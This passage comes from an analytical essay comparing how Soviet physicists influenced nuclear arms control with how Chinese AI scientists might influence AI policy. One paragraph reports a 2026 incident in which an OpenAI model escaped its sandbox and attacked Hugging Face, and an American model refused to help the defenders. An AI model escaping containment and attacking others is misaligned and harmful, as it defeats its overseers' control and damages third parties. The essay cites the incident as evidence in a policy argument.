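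Their economic explanation works best for the broad retreat, which it was meant to explain. It also accounts well for the response to SDI, since a government short of money has little need of a physicist to persuade it to choose the cheaper option. It explains Semipalatinsk much less well. Economic decline gave Gorbachev a reason to want an end to the arms race, but not a reason to let a private American group set up instruments near his main nuclear test site while Washington offered nothing in return. Risse-Kappen argues more generally that theories of this kind cannot account for the specific content of the Soviet change. Evangelista, however, includes the cost of the arms race among the factors that favoured restraint in Moscow, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. It would be fair to attribute the direction of policy mostly to the economy and particular steps partly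 to the scientists.

Even that division depends heavily on the memories of Velikhov and his colleagues, and the scholarship is not a fully independent check on them. Evangelista interviewed Velikhov and Sagdeev and drew on von Hippel's 1989 article for his account of the monitoring project, and von Hippel in turn cites Evangelista's later book in support. Evangelista also worked in the Soviet archives, but *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Russian Peace and Democracy's notes on a conversation with him, records that he found less there than one might hope.

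### What the view predicts for China

If Evangelista is right, most of the Chinese scientists who sign international statements will never influence a decision, and adding more signatures will not help much. A single scientist whom Xi trusted could matter a great deal, because ministries and generals would find it hard to stop an idea that Xi had taken up.

The best evidence for this view would be a Chinese counterpart to Semipalatinsk, a decision in which a scientist's advice prevailed over the responsible ministry's position. A new body such as CnAISDA is weaker evidence, because a government can create one without changing its position on anything. Soviet scientists talked to Americans for years with little result, then saw several results within two years of Gorbachev taking power. A long period without results in China would therefore not refute the view.

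Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran concede that the present governments in Beijing, Moscow and Washington have not welcomed ideas from independent scientists, but they take some comfort from how few people in 1985 foresaw what Gorbachev would do.

Evangelista has been cautious about applying his argument to China. In a 2023 talk to physicists in Trieste, which was about nuclear weapons rather than AI, he pointed out that the Soviet economy had been in relative decline from the 1970s, while China's was strong and growing relative to the American one. The physicists' meetings had been special because contacts between Soviet and American citizens were rare. Chinese and Americans meet routinely, so a professor with foreign friends has less to offer a leader. He also wondered whether disputes over trade, the South China Sea or Xinjiang would hinder cooperation. He left open whether Chinese scientists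 have privileged access to their leaders, and whether those leaders could act on their advice if the rest of the security establishment opposed it.

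## The view that leaders decide first and use scientists afterwards

Gorbachev announced his moratorium on nuclear tests before Velikhov found a way to verify it. A sceptic would say this order is usual in a closed state. The leader chooses an aim, then picks scientists who can serve it and sends them abroad to argue for it. He may also listen to their advice, but he acts on it only when he already leans that way. On this view, a joint statement by Soviet and Western physicists is poor evidence that arguments had changed anyone's mind in Moscow, because the Party had chosen the Soviet participants and told them what to support.

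In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) cite critics of Pugwash who regarded scientists campaigning for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Kraft et al. accept that Moscow tried to steer Western debates about peace, but find the effect on policy far from clear.

The dispute over nuclear testing between 1957 and 1963 is a good test of the sceptical view. The same few weapons physicists kept giving the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, much the same advice, to stop exploding bombs in the atmosphere. If the sceptics are right, his decisions should have followed his own aims, regardless of the physicists' access to him or how well they argued.

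### How the Party prepared its delegates

In the mid-1950s a few Soviet scientists began attending conferences abroad again. These trips soon took on an official and strategic character, according to da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov's *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*. Lüscher's *Party, Peers, Publicity* (2020) uses the records of the Soviet Pugwash committee to show how this worked at the Pugwash conferences.

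The Politburo, then called the Presidium, approved the delegates. To the first Pugwash conference, in July 1957, it sent Topchiev, the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin and Vladimir Pavlichenko, who went as a translator and watched the others for the KGB. According to *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, Sakharov's views were close to those of Pugwash, but the leadership barred him from taking part because he did secret military work. He had thought harder than any other Soviet physicist about deaths from fallout, but he did not attend a Pugwash conference until 1988, so he never discussed the subject there with foreign colleagues while the tests were going on.

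Soviet delegates travelled with written directives, which ran to twelve pages for the second conference, in Canada in spring 1958. The delegates were to open with the Soviet satellites, present disarmament proposals as their own and press for an end to testing. They were also to blame radiation hazards on weapons alone and deny that nuclear materials for peaceful use endangered anyone. For the third conference, that September, their instructions included condemning American and British actions in the Middle East. In 1959 they were instructed in advance to dismiss Western doubts about whether inspectors could detect underground explosions, a question physicists could have investigated together.

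After Pugwash conferences, the Soviet delegates reported to the Academy and the Central Committee. The public statement from the 1960 Moscow conference described the discussions as cordial, but the Soviet delegation's internal report dwelt on quarrels with the Americans and assured the leadership that the scientists had kept to the Party line. Petrova (2025), in *Пагуошская конференция 1960 года в Москве в контексте культурной дипломатии Советского Союза*, also found that the Soviet arguments there fully matched the Party's guidelines. In 1982 Sakharov was still complaining, in a letter to Pugwash, that its Soviet delegates were "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine". According to *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, his letter never reached the anniversary meeting he wrote it for.

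In August 1957 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, advised the Central Committee that scientists' authority could strengthen the Soviet call for a test ban. The committee ordered a press campaign and a large conference. Within a fortnight organisers had collected 198 scientists' signatures for a statement backing the latest Soviet proposal, and in early September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in Moscow. The chemist Nikolai Semenov told them he was happy to find that the government shared their view.

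All this fits the sceptical view, but the records also show scientists taking an idea to the leadership. At the conference in spring 1958, the Hungarian-born American physicist Leo Szilard suggested a small, unofficial meeting of American and Soviet scientists. Topchiev took the idea home, and in June he, Kurchatov and Efim Slavskii, the minister responsible for nuclear weapons, put it to Khrushchev. The Politburo agreed within weeks. The meeting finally took place in December 1960 and grew into the SADS group.

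Khrushchev risked little by agreeing to a meeting. When Szilard sent a paper that accepted nuclear deterrence, contrary to the Soviet line of complete disarmament, Topchiev passed it to the Central Committee with a hostile summary and advised against publishing it. Khrushchev did not answer Szilard's letter. Topchiev could get a foreign idea to Soviet leaders, but he also framed it for them, and he had his own position to protect.

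The American physicist Victor Weisskopf thought that Soviet delegates always spoke for their government, and that this made them useful because they were close to the decision-makers. The British government saw its own scientists as useful in the same way. Sachse, in a companion chapter to Lüscher's, writes that the Foreign Office tried to influence who attended the 1962 conferences and what they said. Lüscher cautions that the Soviet directives show what the Party wanted. There is little evidence of what delegates said in private, where they were freer to depart from their instructions.

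### The halt of March 1958

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting nuclear tests. It had just finished a series, and the United States was about to begin a large one in the Pacific. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, notes that the announcement put the American government under great political pressure.

Khrushchev (1958) explained his reasons to the Chinese premier a few days later in *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai*. He wrote that fallout was harming people's health and threatening future generations. To support this, he cited an appeal to the United Nations by 9,235 academics in 44 countries, much as Gromyko had recommended the year before. He also argued that an agreement would be easier while only three countries had the bomb. China had already started a bomb programme with Soviet help, which made this an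 awkward point to raise with Zhou. Khrushchev reserved the right to resume testing if the United States and Britain did not stop.

Soviet physicists had been working on the same danger. In 1957 Kurchatov asked Sakharov for an article denouncing the American "clean" bomb, a hydrogen bomb designed to leave less radioactive debris. The article was meant as propaganda, but Sakharov based it on a serious calculation. Even a clean bomb releases vast numbers of neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. It passes into plants and then into people, and for thousands of years it gives each person a tiny extra dose of radiation.

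Sakharov assumed that radiation has no safe threshold, so even a dose too small to cause visible illness slightly raises the chance of an early death. He calculated the expected number of deaths by multiplying that chance by the number of people exposed and adding up the results over the life of the carbon-14. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, he arrived at 6,600 deaths worldwide for each megaton exploded (the force of a million tons of TNT) over 8,000 years, roughly the average lifetime of a carbon-14 atom. In his memoirs, quoted in sakharov.space's *Responsibility of the Scientist*, he gave a figure of 10,000 deaths per megaton for atmospheric tests in general.

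No one could ever identify these victims among the many more people who die of other causes. Most of Sakharov's Soviet colleagues thought the tests were practically safe, as did the American weapons physicist Edward Teller. Sakharov answered that a scientist's conscience should not distinguish between living people and those not yet born.

Lüscher, following the historian Paul Josephson, attributes the Soviet halt to nuclear tests in March 1958 partly to Sakharov. The dates suggest a smaller role. Sakharov's article came out shortly after the halt, and according to Khrushchev, the Soviet government had been proposing an end to tests for three years. Khrushchev could have seen the argument before it was published, since Kurchatov had commissioned it, but it would have supported a policy he already had. The physicists' advice matched Khrushchev's aims, so we cannot tell from the halt alone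 which of them mattered.

### Geneva and Yalta

In July and August 1958, Soviet, American and British experts met in Geneva to work out how to police a test ban. Von Hippel writes that this was the first time American and Soviet scientists had cooperated technically in support of arms control. The geophysicist Evgenii Fedorov headed the Soviet team. The experts agreed on a system of monitoring stations inside the countries concerned, and the three governments then opened negotiations on a treaty.

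Khrushchev may have accepted the principle of international supervision before the experts met, leaving them to work out the details. He told Zhou in April 1958 that his government's earlier proposal had included such supervision, though Lüscher describes the Soviet proposal of June 1957 as a moratorium without inspection. If Khrushchev's account was true, scientists did not have to win that principle from a secretive government, even though the network of stations on Soviet soil suggests that they did. The Soviet team also worked under much tighter political supervision than the others.

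When the treaty talks opened that autumn, the American delegation presented new data suggesting that the system might need more stations. It also asked whether a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. According to von Hippel, the Soviet side found it hard to believe that Washington would change its position on such an important matter just because of scientific findings. Soviet officials seem to have assumed that American scientists, too, were there to support a decision already made.

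By then Khrushchev had ended his own halt to testing. The United States and Britain had continued testing through the summer, and Soviet weapons designers were preparing to resume. In a memoir page reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Sakharov describes a visit that September to Kurchatov, whom he considered the only person with any chance of influencing Khrushchev. Sakharov feared that new Soviet tests would delay a ban for years and lead to tens or even hundreds of megatons of further explosions.

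He proposed a technical alternative in which the Soviet Union would hold no tests within a year of Khrushchev's announcement. Designers would rework the devices awaiting tests so that the armed forces could deploy them untested, and the ministry would drop its rule that every new weapon had to be exploded first. The ministry would also invest in computers and in experiments that modelled parts of a weapon without a full explosion. This plan would have let Khrushchev keep his halt without giving up new weapons.

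Kurchatov agreed and, although seriously ill, flew to see Khrushchev, who was on holiday at Yalta. Khrushchev turned the proposals down, and Soviet testing resumed on 30 September. Sakharov heard that Khrushchev was extremely displeased and that he never trusted Kurchatov again, but Sakharov admitted he did not know the details of the two men's conversation.

This puts Kurchatov at the third degree of access on testing as well as on building the bomb. He spoke to Khrushchev in person about the decision to resume tests before it took effect, and failed to change it. Three months earlier, Khrushchev and his colleagues had approved a proposal for a scientists' meeting that Kurchatov had signed with Topchiev and Slavskii. The difference was that he was now asking Khrushchev to hold back while the Americans and British kept testing. His standing had hardly changed in those three months, and his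 advice was not obviously weak. In November, once all three countries had finished their tests, they began a joint moratorium that lasted almost three years.

### The rebuke of July 1961

In the summer of 1961, Khrushchev decided to end the moratorium on nuclear tests, and in July he called a meeting at the Kremlin to announce the decision. Only Sakharov openly objected. He argued that new tests would bring little technical gain and would damage international security. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. According to von Hippel (2017), Khrushchev's reason was that he needed tests to show the United States that the Soviet Union could not be intimidated.

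Sakharov was at the second degree here, since Khrushchev heard him in person but only after deciding to hold the tests. His technical case was irrelevant because Khrushchev wanted the explosions as a signal, and a smaller technical gain did not make them less impressive. Sakharov then helped prepare the tests, including a 50-megaton bomb exploded on 30 October, the most powerful ever detonated. By his lower estimate of deaths per megaton, the bomb would eventually kill about 330,000 people.

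Sakharov also lost a narrower dispute the following year. Two weapons laboratories had developed nearly identical devices, and officials planned to test both in September 1962. Sakharov tried to stop the second test because it would produce fallout for no purpose. According to sakharov.space, officials secretly brought it forward so that he could not interfere. His argument did not depend on foreign policy, and few people in the country could have made it with more authority. This time the obstacle was the weapons establishment itself, which had two rival laboratories to satisfy.

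### Where the partial ban came from

The best case against the sceptical view is the treaty that the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed in August 1963, because weapons scientists had urged Khrushchev to accept this arrangement. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but still allowed them underground.

Viktor Adamskii was a theoretical physicist at Arzamas-16, the secret laboratory where Sakharov worked. In his essay *Dear Mr. Krushchev*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he recalls that he and his colleagues worried about fallout and tried to persuade Soviet policymakers to ban all nuclear tests except underground ones. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Adamskii brought him the idea in 1962. Sakharov took it to Slavskii, who promised to pass it on and later told him that people at the top were interested.

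The American Institute of Physics credits Sakharov with convincing the Soviet leaders to accept an American proposal for a limited ban, and sakharov.space states that a breakthrough became possible only after he had convinced Khrushchev. Neither cites a document from the leadership to support this. Sakharov himself made a more modest claim, saying he was proud of his "contribution" to the treaty.

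The idea of a partial test ban was not new either, so Khrushchev did not need scientists at Arzamas-16 to tell him about it. President John F. Kennedy had proposed an end to atmospheric tests in September 1961. *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, a news summary from that month, records that Khrushchev rejected the proposal and insisted on a German peace treaty and complete disarmament first. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties in Geneva, one banning all tests and the other banning all but underground tests. A record of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC) shows that the American delegate preferred the full ban but offered to sign the partial one.

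By the time he accepted it, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the two countries close to nuclear war and, in von Hippel's view, sobered both sides for a while. Both had also carried out long series of tests since 1961. They still could not agree on a full ban, because Washington wanted inspections that Moscow found too intrusive. A ban on atmospheric tests alone avoided that problem, since each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory.

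The physicists' advice had changed too. In 1958 and 1961 they had asked Khrushchev to stop testing, but now they were asking him to move the tests underground, which both their own laboratory and the ministry could accept. Sachse cites the historian Paul Rubinson's finding that scientists on both sides helped make a comprehensive ban impossible. A message from Soviet weapons designers that a partial ban would not cripple their work could have been more useful to Khrushchev in 1963 than any estimate of deaths from fallout.

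Sachse herself gives some credit to Pugwash meetings, where Fedorov and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, kept up contacts through the crises of the early 1960s. That is plausible, but maintaining contacts is different from changing what leaders decide.

Good evidence shows that weapons scientists proposed the formula to their superiors before Khrushchev accepted it. The only evidence that it reached the leadership is Sakharov's recollection that Slavskii said so, and nothing suggests that Khrushchev would have refused the treaty without it. The scientists therefore probably reached the third degree on the test ban, but the case for the fourth is weak. Khrushchev's changed aims explain the timing of the treaty better than anything the physicists did, though the physicists may have made it easier for him to win the support of his own weapons establishment.

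### Kapitsa's letters

Pyotr Kapitsa wrote dozens of letters to Stalin, and some worked. After the security police arrested the physicist Lev Landau in 1938, Kapitsa appealed to Stalin and other leaders, insisting that Soviet science needed Landau. The police released Landau a year later on Kapitsa's personal guarantee, at no loss to a state that had a use for him.

Letters about the atomic bomb were riskier. In October and November 1945 Kapitsa complained to Stalin about Beria's management of the project. He compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton but can't read the score, and he objected to copying American methods when Soviet scientists might find a cheaper way. He asked to leave the project if nothing changed. Stalin released him in December and kept Beria and the American design. In April 1946 Stalin wrote that he had received all of Kapitsa's letters and found much in them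 instructive. That August the government dismissed Kapitsa from his institute, and he spent years doing experiments at his country house.

Stalin read Kapitsa's letters, sometimes with interest, but they made no difference to how he built the bomb. Physicists had more success when they appealed to Stalin's own aims. In 1952 a naval newspaper attacked "reactionary Einsteinism", and physicists feared a purge like the one that had wrecked Soviet genetics. Eleven of them, including Artsimovich and Sakharov, wrote to Beria that relativity and quantum theory were the basis of atomic technology. The purge never came, though Stalin's death three months later may have helped prevent it.

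Kapitsa got his institute back in 1955 and began writing to Khrushchev about the state of Soviet science and his wish to travel. Khrushchev would not let him go abroad, and in retirement admitted that he regretted it. Kapitsa could meet foreign colleagues when the Pugwash conference met in Moscow in 1960. But although he had been able to write to Soviet leaders for thirty years, he did not leave the country until 1965, after Khrushchev had fallen from power.

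### Who may travel from China

Recent reports suggest that China controls some of its AI specialists' travel in a similar way. Early in 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that they might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might detain executives to gain leverage over Beijing. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards whom they had met. Soviet Pugwash delegates also had to report whom they had met. The technology news site *The Information* reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

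In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had told two co-founders of Manus, which makes AI agents, not to leave China while the government reviewed the company's sale to the American company Meta. There is no indication that the founders' views on AI risk had anything to do with the restriction.

These restrictions are looser than Soviet ones. Soviet scientists needed permission for any foreign trip, whereas many Chinese researchers study and work abroad, and the advice reported in 2025 was not a ban. The reports also mostly concern people with valuable technical or commercial knowledge. Yao, by contrast, helped convene an IDAIS meeting in Venice in September 2024. Chinese state universities approve their staff's official trips, so professors who attend such meetings usually have at least their employer's consent.

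A sceptic would take that consent as a sign that Beijing finds the meetings useful, and would expect China to create bodies such as CnAISDA, which deals mainly with people abroad. But no one has published a Chinese counterpart to the twelve-page directive of 1958, and permission to attend a meeting is much weaker evidence of control than instructions on what to say there. The travel limits have a more immediate effect on who takes part. Western scientists can meet China's senior professors and policy scholars fairly easily, but have less chance of meeting the engineers who build its most advanced models, just as their predecessors at Pugwash met Topchiev but had to wait until 1988 to meet Sakharov.

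## The view that AI professors lack the standing of weapons physicists

Most of the Chinese scientists who sign international statements on AI risk do not build the country's most advanced AI models. Engineers whom Chinese officials discourage from travelling do that work. Soviet leaders had to deal with physicists because the physicists had built the bomb and ran the institutes that improved it. A Tsinghua professor has prestige and perhaps a committee seat, but China could probably go on building AI without that professor's help. If so, Evangelista's account of how a trusted scientist can influence a closed leadership may not apply to China, whose leaders have less reason to listen to a professor.

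### Who builds the technology and who owns it

Evangelista attributed the Soviet physicists' privileged access to respect for scientists. That respect had a practical basis in the state's need for their knowledge, as they reminded Beria in 1952. The state needed physicists as a group but could usually manage without any one of them. The bomb project, for example, went ahead after Kapitsa left it.

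*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. A recurring point in these works is that states controlled nuclear technology from early on, while private industry dominates AI. In China, too, companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot develop the leading models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that central and local governments are seeking shares in start-ups. Owning shares gives officials more control over the companies without making officials any more dependent on professors.

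Scientists at the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory come closer to the position of the Soviet weapons physicists. They train large models and run OpenCompass, a testing system that covers hundreds of benchmarks. But Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to examine a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve one. Kurchatov did not need a private company's permission to inspect a bomb. Many Chinese companies publish their models' trained parameters, so the laboratory can test those models after release, too late to prevent it.

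The Soviet state's need for physicists did not guarantee them much influence. Khrushchev overruled Kurchatov in 1958 and Sakharov in 1961, even though he badly needed weapons designers at the time. Velikhov, who has the best claim to have changed a decision, made his name in fusion research, and at Semipalatinsk he relied more on Gorbachev's trust than on any weapons work. A Chinese scientist could in principle win similar trust without having built anything the state needs.

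### Company founders and the leadership

On 20 January 2025, after DeepSeek released its R1 model around noon, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a symposium held by Premier Li Qiang at Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound in Beijing. Li wanted comments on the draft of his annual Government Work Report (*DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable*, 2025). According to the technology policy site Geopolitechs, Liang was the only guest from a company that makes large language models. Television footage showed him sitting among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state companies, according to a Reuters profile on Fidelity's website, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. He must have received the invitation before R1 alarmed foreign stock markets later that month, so officials had already noticed him.

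Four weeks later, on 17 February, Liang attended a meeting with Xi Jinping that commentators often cite as proof of his access. RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, counted 31 entrepreneurs in the room, six of whom had the chance to speak. The Chinese government's website, gov.cn, lists the six, who included the heads of Huawei, the electric-car maker BYD and the robot maker Unitree, but not Liang. He may have talked to Xi informally, but only the January meeting clearly puts him at the second degree of access, where a leader hears someone in person.

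Yan Junjie, the chief executive of the AI company MiniMax, attended the premier's symposium in January 2026. Zhang Yushuo notes in *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan at Symposium* that Yan was only the second guest from an AI company, after Liang. The president of Peking University and the head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's think tank, spoke at the same meeting. These meetings are therefore also open to senior academics, and with one guest from an AI company each year, founders do not dominate them.

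Companies have a stronger claim to the third degree of access, which is being heard on a decision before leaders make it. In *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, Potkin (2026) reported for Reuters that officials had spent the previous month discussing possible limits with leading technology companies, and that the limits might also cover unreleased models. The Straits Times (2026), which carried the story, named Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai among those present. Officials had good reason to consult the companies, which hold the models and would have to block foreign users.

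The extent and effect of such consultation are less clear. At the Shanghai conference that July, heads of AI laboratories told Graylin that the government had not pressured them to close their models. Graylin thought the laboratories might not yet know of the plan, officials might disagree about it, or it might be narrower than it sounded.

### Measuring the danger

Sakharov could estimate deaths per megaton, and von Hippel could show Gorbachev the trace of a half-kiloton explosion. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives another example, from the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. Inspectors had to distinguish the SS-20, which the treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed, although the two looked the same from outside. They did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads, which were arranged differently in the two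 missiles.

Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable measurement can reveal in advance whether an AI system will cause serious harm. Researchers are studying how models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Hatz also notes that experts and governments disagree about AI risk far more than they did about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. One work in the review offers more hope for verifying an AI agreement if inspectors focus on physical things such as chips. Counting chips would show how much computing power a country has, but it would not settle the dispute about what a model might do with that power.

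The difference in standing is real but easy to exaggerate. Sakharov's figures did not settle the argument about fallout. Seismology was most useful after Gorbachev had stopped nuclear testing and wanted to show that he was keeping his word. By analogy, a Chinese scientist might influence policy by providing a reliable test of whether a company had broken a rule that Beijing already wanted to enforce, without having to prove that AI threatens humanity.

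Some evidence about AI now also comes from events instead of forecasts. Graylin and colleagues describe how, in 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, an enclosed test environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The defenders used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, after an American one refused to help. An incident like this is easier to present to a leader than a prediction. But a leader cannot judge from it how often such incidents will happen, whereas Sakharov offered figures for how often fallout would cause harm.

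### Foreign contacts and economic growth

Evangelista contrasts the Soviet Union with China on two points, the rarity of foreign contacts and the state of the economy, and both also bear on a scientist's standing. Evangelista quotes a 1972 draft memorandum from the Academy's archive in which Millionshchikov wrote that Pugwash mattered because it brought together people who understood the problems and could unofficially inform the government bodies dealing with them.

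China's leaders can often ask foreigners directly. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) describes an October 2026 meeting where Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo's innermost group, its Standing Committee, discussed how to develop and govern AI with the advisory board of Tsinghua's business school. Apple's Tim Cook chairs the board, whose members are foreign and Chinese executives, business-school deans and scholars.

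Cook can't advise on whether people can control an advanced model as well as a computer scientist could, and his fellow board members told Ding that they remained committed to the Chinese market. Technical contacts may also be getting scarcer. If officials stop company engineers from traveling abroad, professors who can still attend meetings there will have more to tell their leaders that the leaders can't easily learn elsewhere.

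The cost of the arms race gave Soviet leaders an economic reason for restraint well before Gorbachev. "Missiles are not cucumbers, one cannot eat them," Khrushchev said in 1960, adding that a country needed only a certain number to deter an attack. By contrast, Premier Li Qiang told a business audience in June 2026 that China's AI sector had seen "explosive growth", according to Xinhua's *(Summer Davos) China's AI sector sees "explosive growth"* (2026). A second Xinhua report, *(Summer Davos) China to continue to participate in global governance on AI* (2026), records his warning that the risk of "technological runaway" had become more pronounced. Li evidently takes the danger seriously enough to mention it, but he also expects AI to make China richer.

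Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Beijing tends to tighten control when it feels technologically strong and the economy can absorb the effects, and to loosen it when it feels weak. In 2021, when the economy grew by 8.4 per cent, the government was cracking down on technology companies. Growth fell to 3.1 per cent in 2022, the year ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind, and regulators became more lenient. By 2025 Chinese models were strong again, but the wider economy had not recovered.

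So Evangelista's economic contrast needs some adjustment. A Soviet leader saved money by building fewer missiles, but a Chinese leader who slows AI down gives up growth he is counting on, and will probably be least willing to do so when the economy is weak. Scientists worried about catastrophe can take only limited encouragement even from the strict period of 2020 to 2022, because the government was mainly trying to control information and the power of large companies.

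### Do ties to industry amount to leverage?

A serious objection to this view rests on Yao's former students and Zhang's years at Baidu. Yao has helped train people across a whole industry, whereas Kurchatov's successors ran one institute. The state depends on that training, even if it does not depend on Yao's own research.

A scientist has leverage if he can withhold something the state needs, or get others to withhold it; having useful acquaintances is not enough. Belfield's work on American and European laboratories gives an example. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield attributed successes of this kind largely to a shortage of skilled researchers, which made employers reluctant to lose them.

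There is no documented case of Yao persuading his former students to delay a model, or of Zhang using his business connections to change an official decision. Some evidence suggests that Yao's concerns have not spread to the industry he helped to staff. Singer and colleagues record that he said at the 2024 World AI Conference that humans were "going to be eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. At the 2026 conference, Graylin gathered that China's leading laboratories generally treated safety as complying with rules and gave little priority to the danger of losing control of AI. That was one visitor's impression, though he had talked to people at several laboratories.

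Skilled engineers are scarce in China too, but the authorities have responded by making it harder for them to leave. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that officials in Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek is based, told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff and screened investors before they could meet its management. This resembles the treatment of Soviet weapons designers, whom the state would not let travel because it needed them, and in this respect DeepSeek's engineers are more like Sakharov than Yao is.

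Chinese scholars helped change an important regulation in 2023. The internet regulator's April draft of its rules for generative AI would have required companies to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which was effectively impossible. Scholars held roundtables and published proposals for softening the draft, while Baidu and other companies lobbied privately. The final version, issued in July, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. But the companies wanted similar changes, and youth unemployment had just reached 21.3 per cent, so the government had its own reasons to help the industry. The episode is good evidence that experts can get officials to listen while a Chinese rule is still in draft, but little evidence of how officials would respond if experts asked for something the companies opposed.

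Soviet physicists seldom withheld their labour either, and Kapitsa was punished when he did. Their advantage over Yao was mostly their authority. Khrushchev could reject Sakharov's advice on testing, but he could hardly claim that Sakharov did not understand bombs. If a company founder assures Xi that a model is safe, Yao has to dispute the claim without having built the model.

### AI researchers as an epistemic community

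Before China's scientists began signing joint statements, scholars had asked whether AI researchers could play the role that nuclear experts had played. In 2020 Belfield concluded that researchers in America and Europe met most of the conditions for influence. More than 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, and campaigners had put the subject on the international agenda but had not secured a ban. Belfield also acknowledged other scholars' doubts that AI researchers were united enough on military uses to match the experts behind the ABM Treaty. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, expected them to play a key role in governing AI, as earlier expert communities had done with nuclear weapons and ozone-damaging chemicals.

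By January 2024, McNamara had warned in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that AI experts had closer ties to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes did, but still thought expert criticism had contributed to the Biden administration's binding safety rules of October 2023. In 2026, Fujimoto and Benz cited Pugwash as a model and urged AI researchers to take a leading part in military arms control, which suggests that researchers were not yet doing so.

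These works are mainly about Western researchers, and the commercial problem looks different in China. Yao and Xue work for a state university, so they seem to have less reason than a company's chief scientist to play down a risk, but they also have less access to what the companies know. They seem to agree more with their Western co-signatories about the danger of losing control of AI than with many of the people building China's models. Soviet weapons scientists also disagreed with one another, for example about fallout, but Sakharov and his opponents worked in the same laboratories from the same data.

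### Three points on which the comparison turns

The case for scientists' influence depends first on whether foreign arguments caused the decisions that followed them. Soviet leaders often adopted a policy after their physicists had discussed it with Americans, but they may also have been responding to costs, failures in their own programmes or American actions. If Western arguments had little effect on Soviet policy, even though the physicists had much higher standing than Chinese AI professors do, there is less reason to expect such arguments to work through the professors.

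China's own bomb designers had far more of the Soviet kind of standing than Yao has. If they used it mostly to get weapons built, giving AI scientists more standing could speed up AI development instead of restraining it.

Chinese AI scientists' access to policymakers may not extend to military matters. Xue advises the State Council, and company founders meet the premier, but China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission. A scientist could help write China's civilian AI rules and still have no say in which weapons use AI or what China offers the United States.

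## Whether foreign scientists' arguments led Moscow to limit missile defences

On 26 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, in which each promised not to defend its whole territory against missiles, though it could still defend two small areas. In 1964 Soviet scientists had found such a limit so unacceptable that they did not bother to study it. If American colleagues persuaded them to accept it, and they then persuaded the Politburo, the treaty is the most important case of scientists getting a closed leadership to adopt a foreign idea.

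In his 1989 article, von Hippel gave the usual version of the story, in which American scientists made their argument in 1964 and Artsimovich and Millionshchikov then "helped bring their government around". The only source his reference list gives for this is a footnote by Raymond Garthoff, a former State Department official, in a 1984 book on missile defence edited by Ashton Carter and David Schwartz.

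### How an attacker defeats a missile defence

At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, from 27 January to 1 February 1964, American scientists argued that a determined enemy could defeat a missile defence, and that building one would make the enemy add more missiles. Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann contributed a paper on missile defence and the arms race.

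An interceptor has only minutes to find and reach a warhead. The attacker can release light decoys with the warhead, and above the atmosphere, where no air slows them, the decoys follow the same path as the warhead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country protects a city with 100 interceptors costing $10 million each, and each interceptor can destroy only one object. Its rival has 20 missiles aimed at the city, with one warhead each. The rival adds nine decoys to each missile at $100,000 per decoy, for a total of $18 million. The defender cannot tell the decoys from the warheads, so it would need another 100 interceptors, costing $1 billion, to cover all 200 objects.

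The rival may also doubt that its decoys will work. To be safe, it assumes that interceptors never miss and builds 100 more warheads, so that 20 will still arrive. If half the interceptors do miss, the city is worse off than it was with no defence.

| Invented case | Incoming objects | Interceptors | Warheads that reach the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20 warheads | None | 20 |
| Perfect interceptors, no response | 20 warheads | 100 | None |
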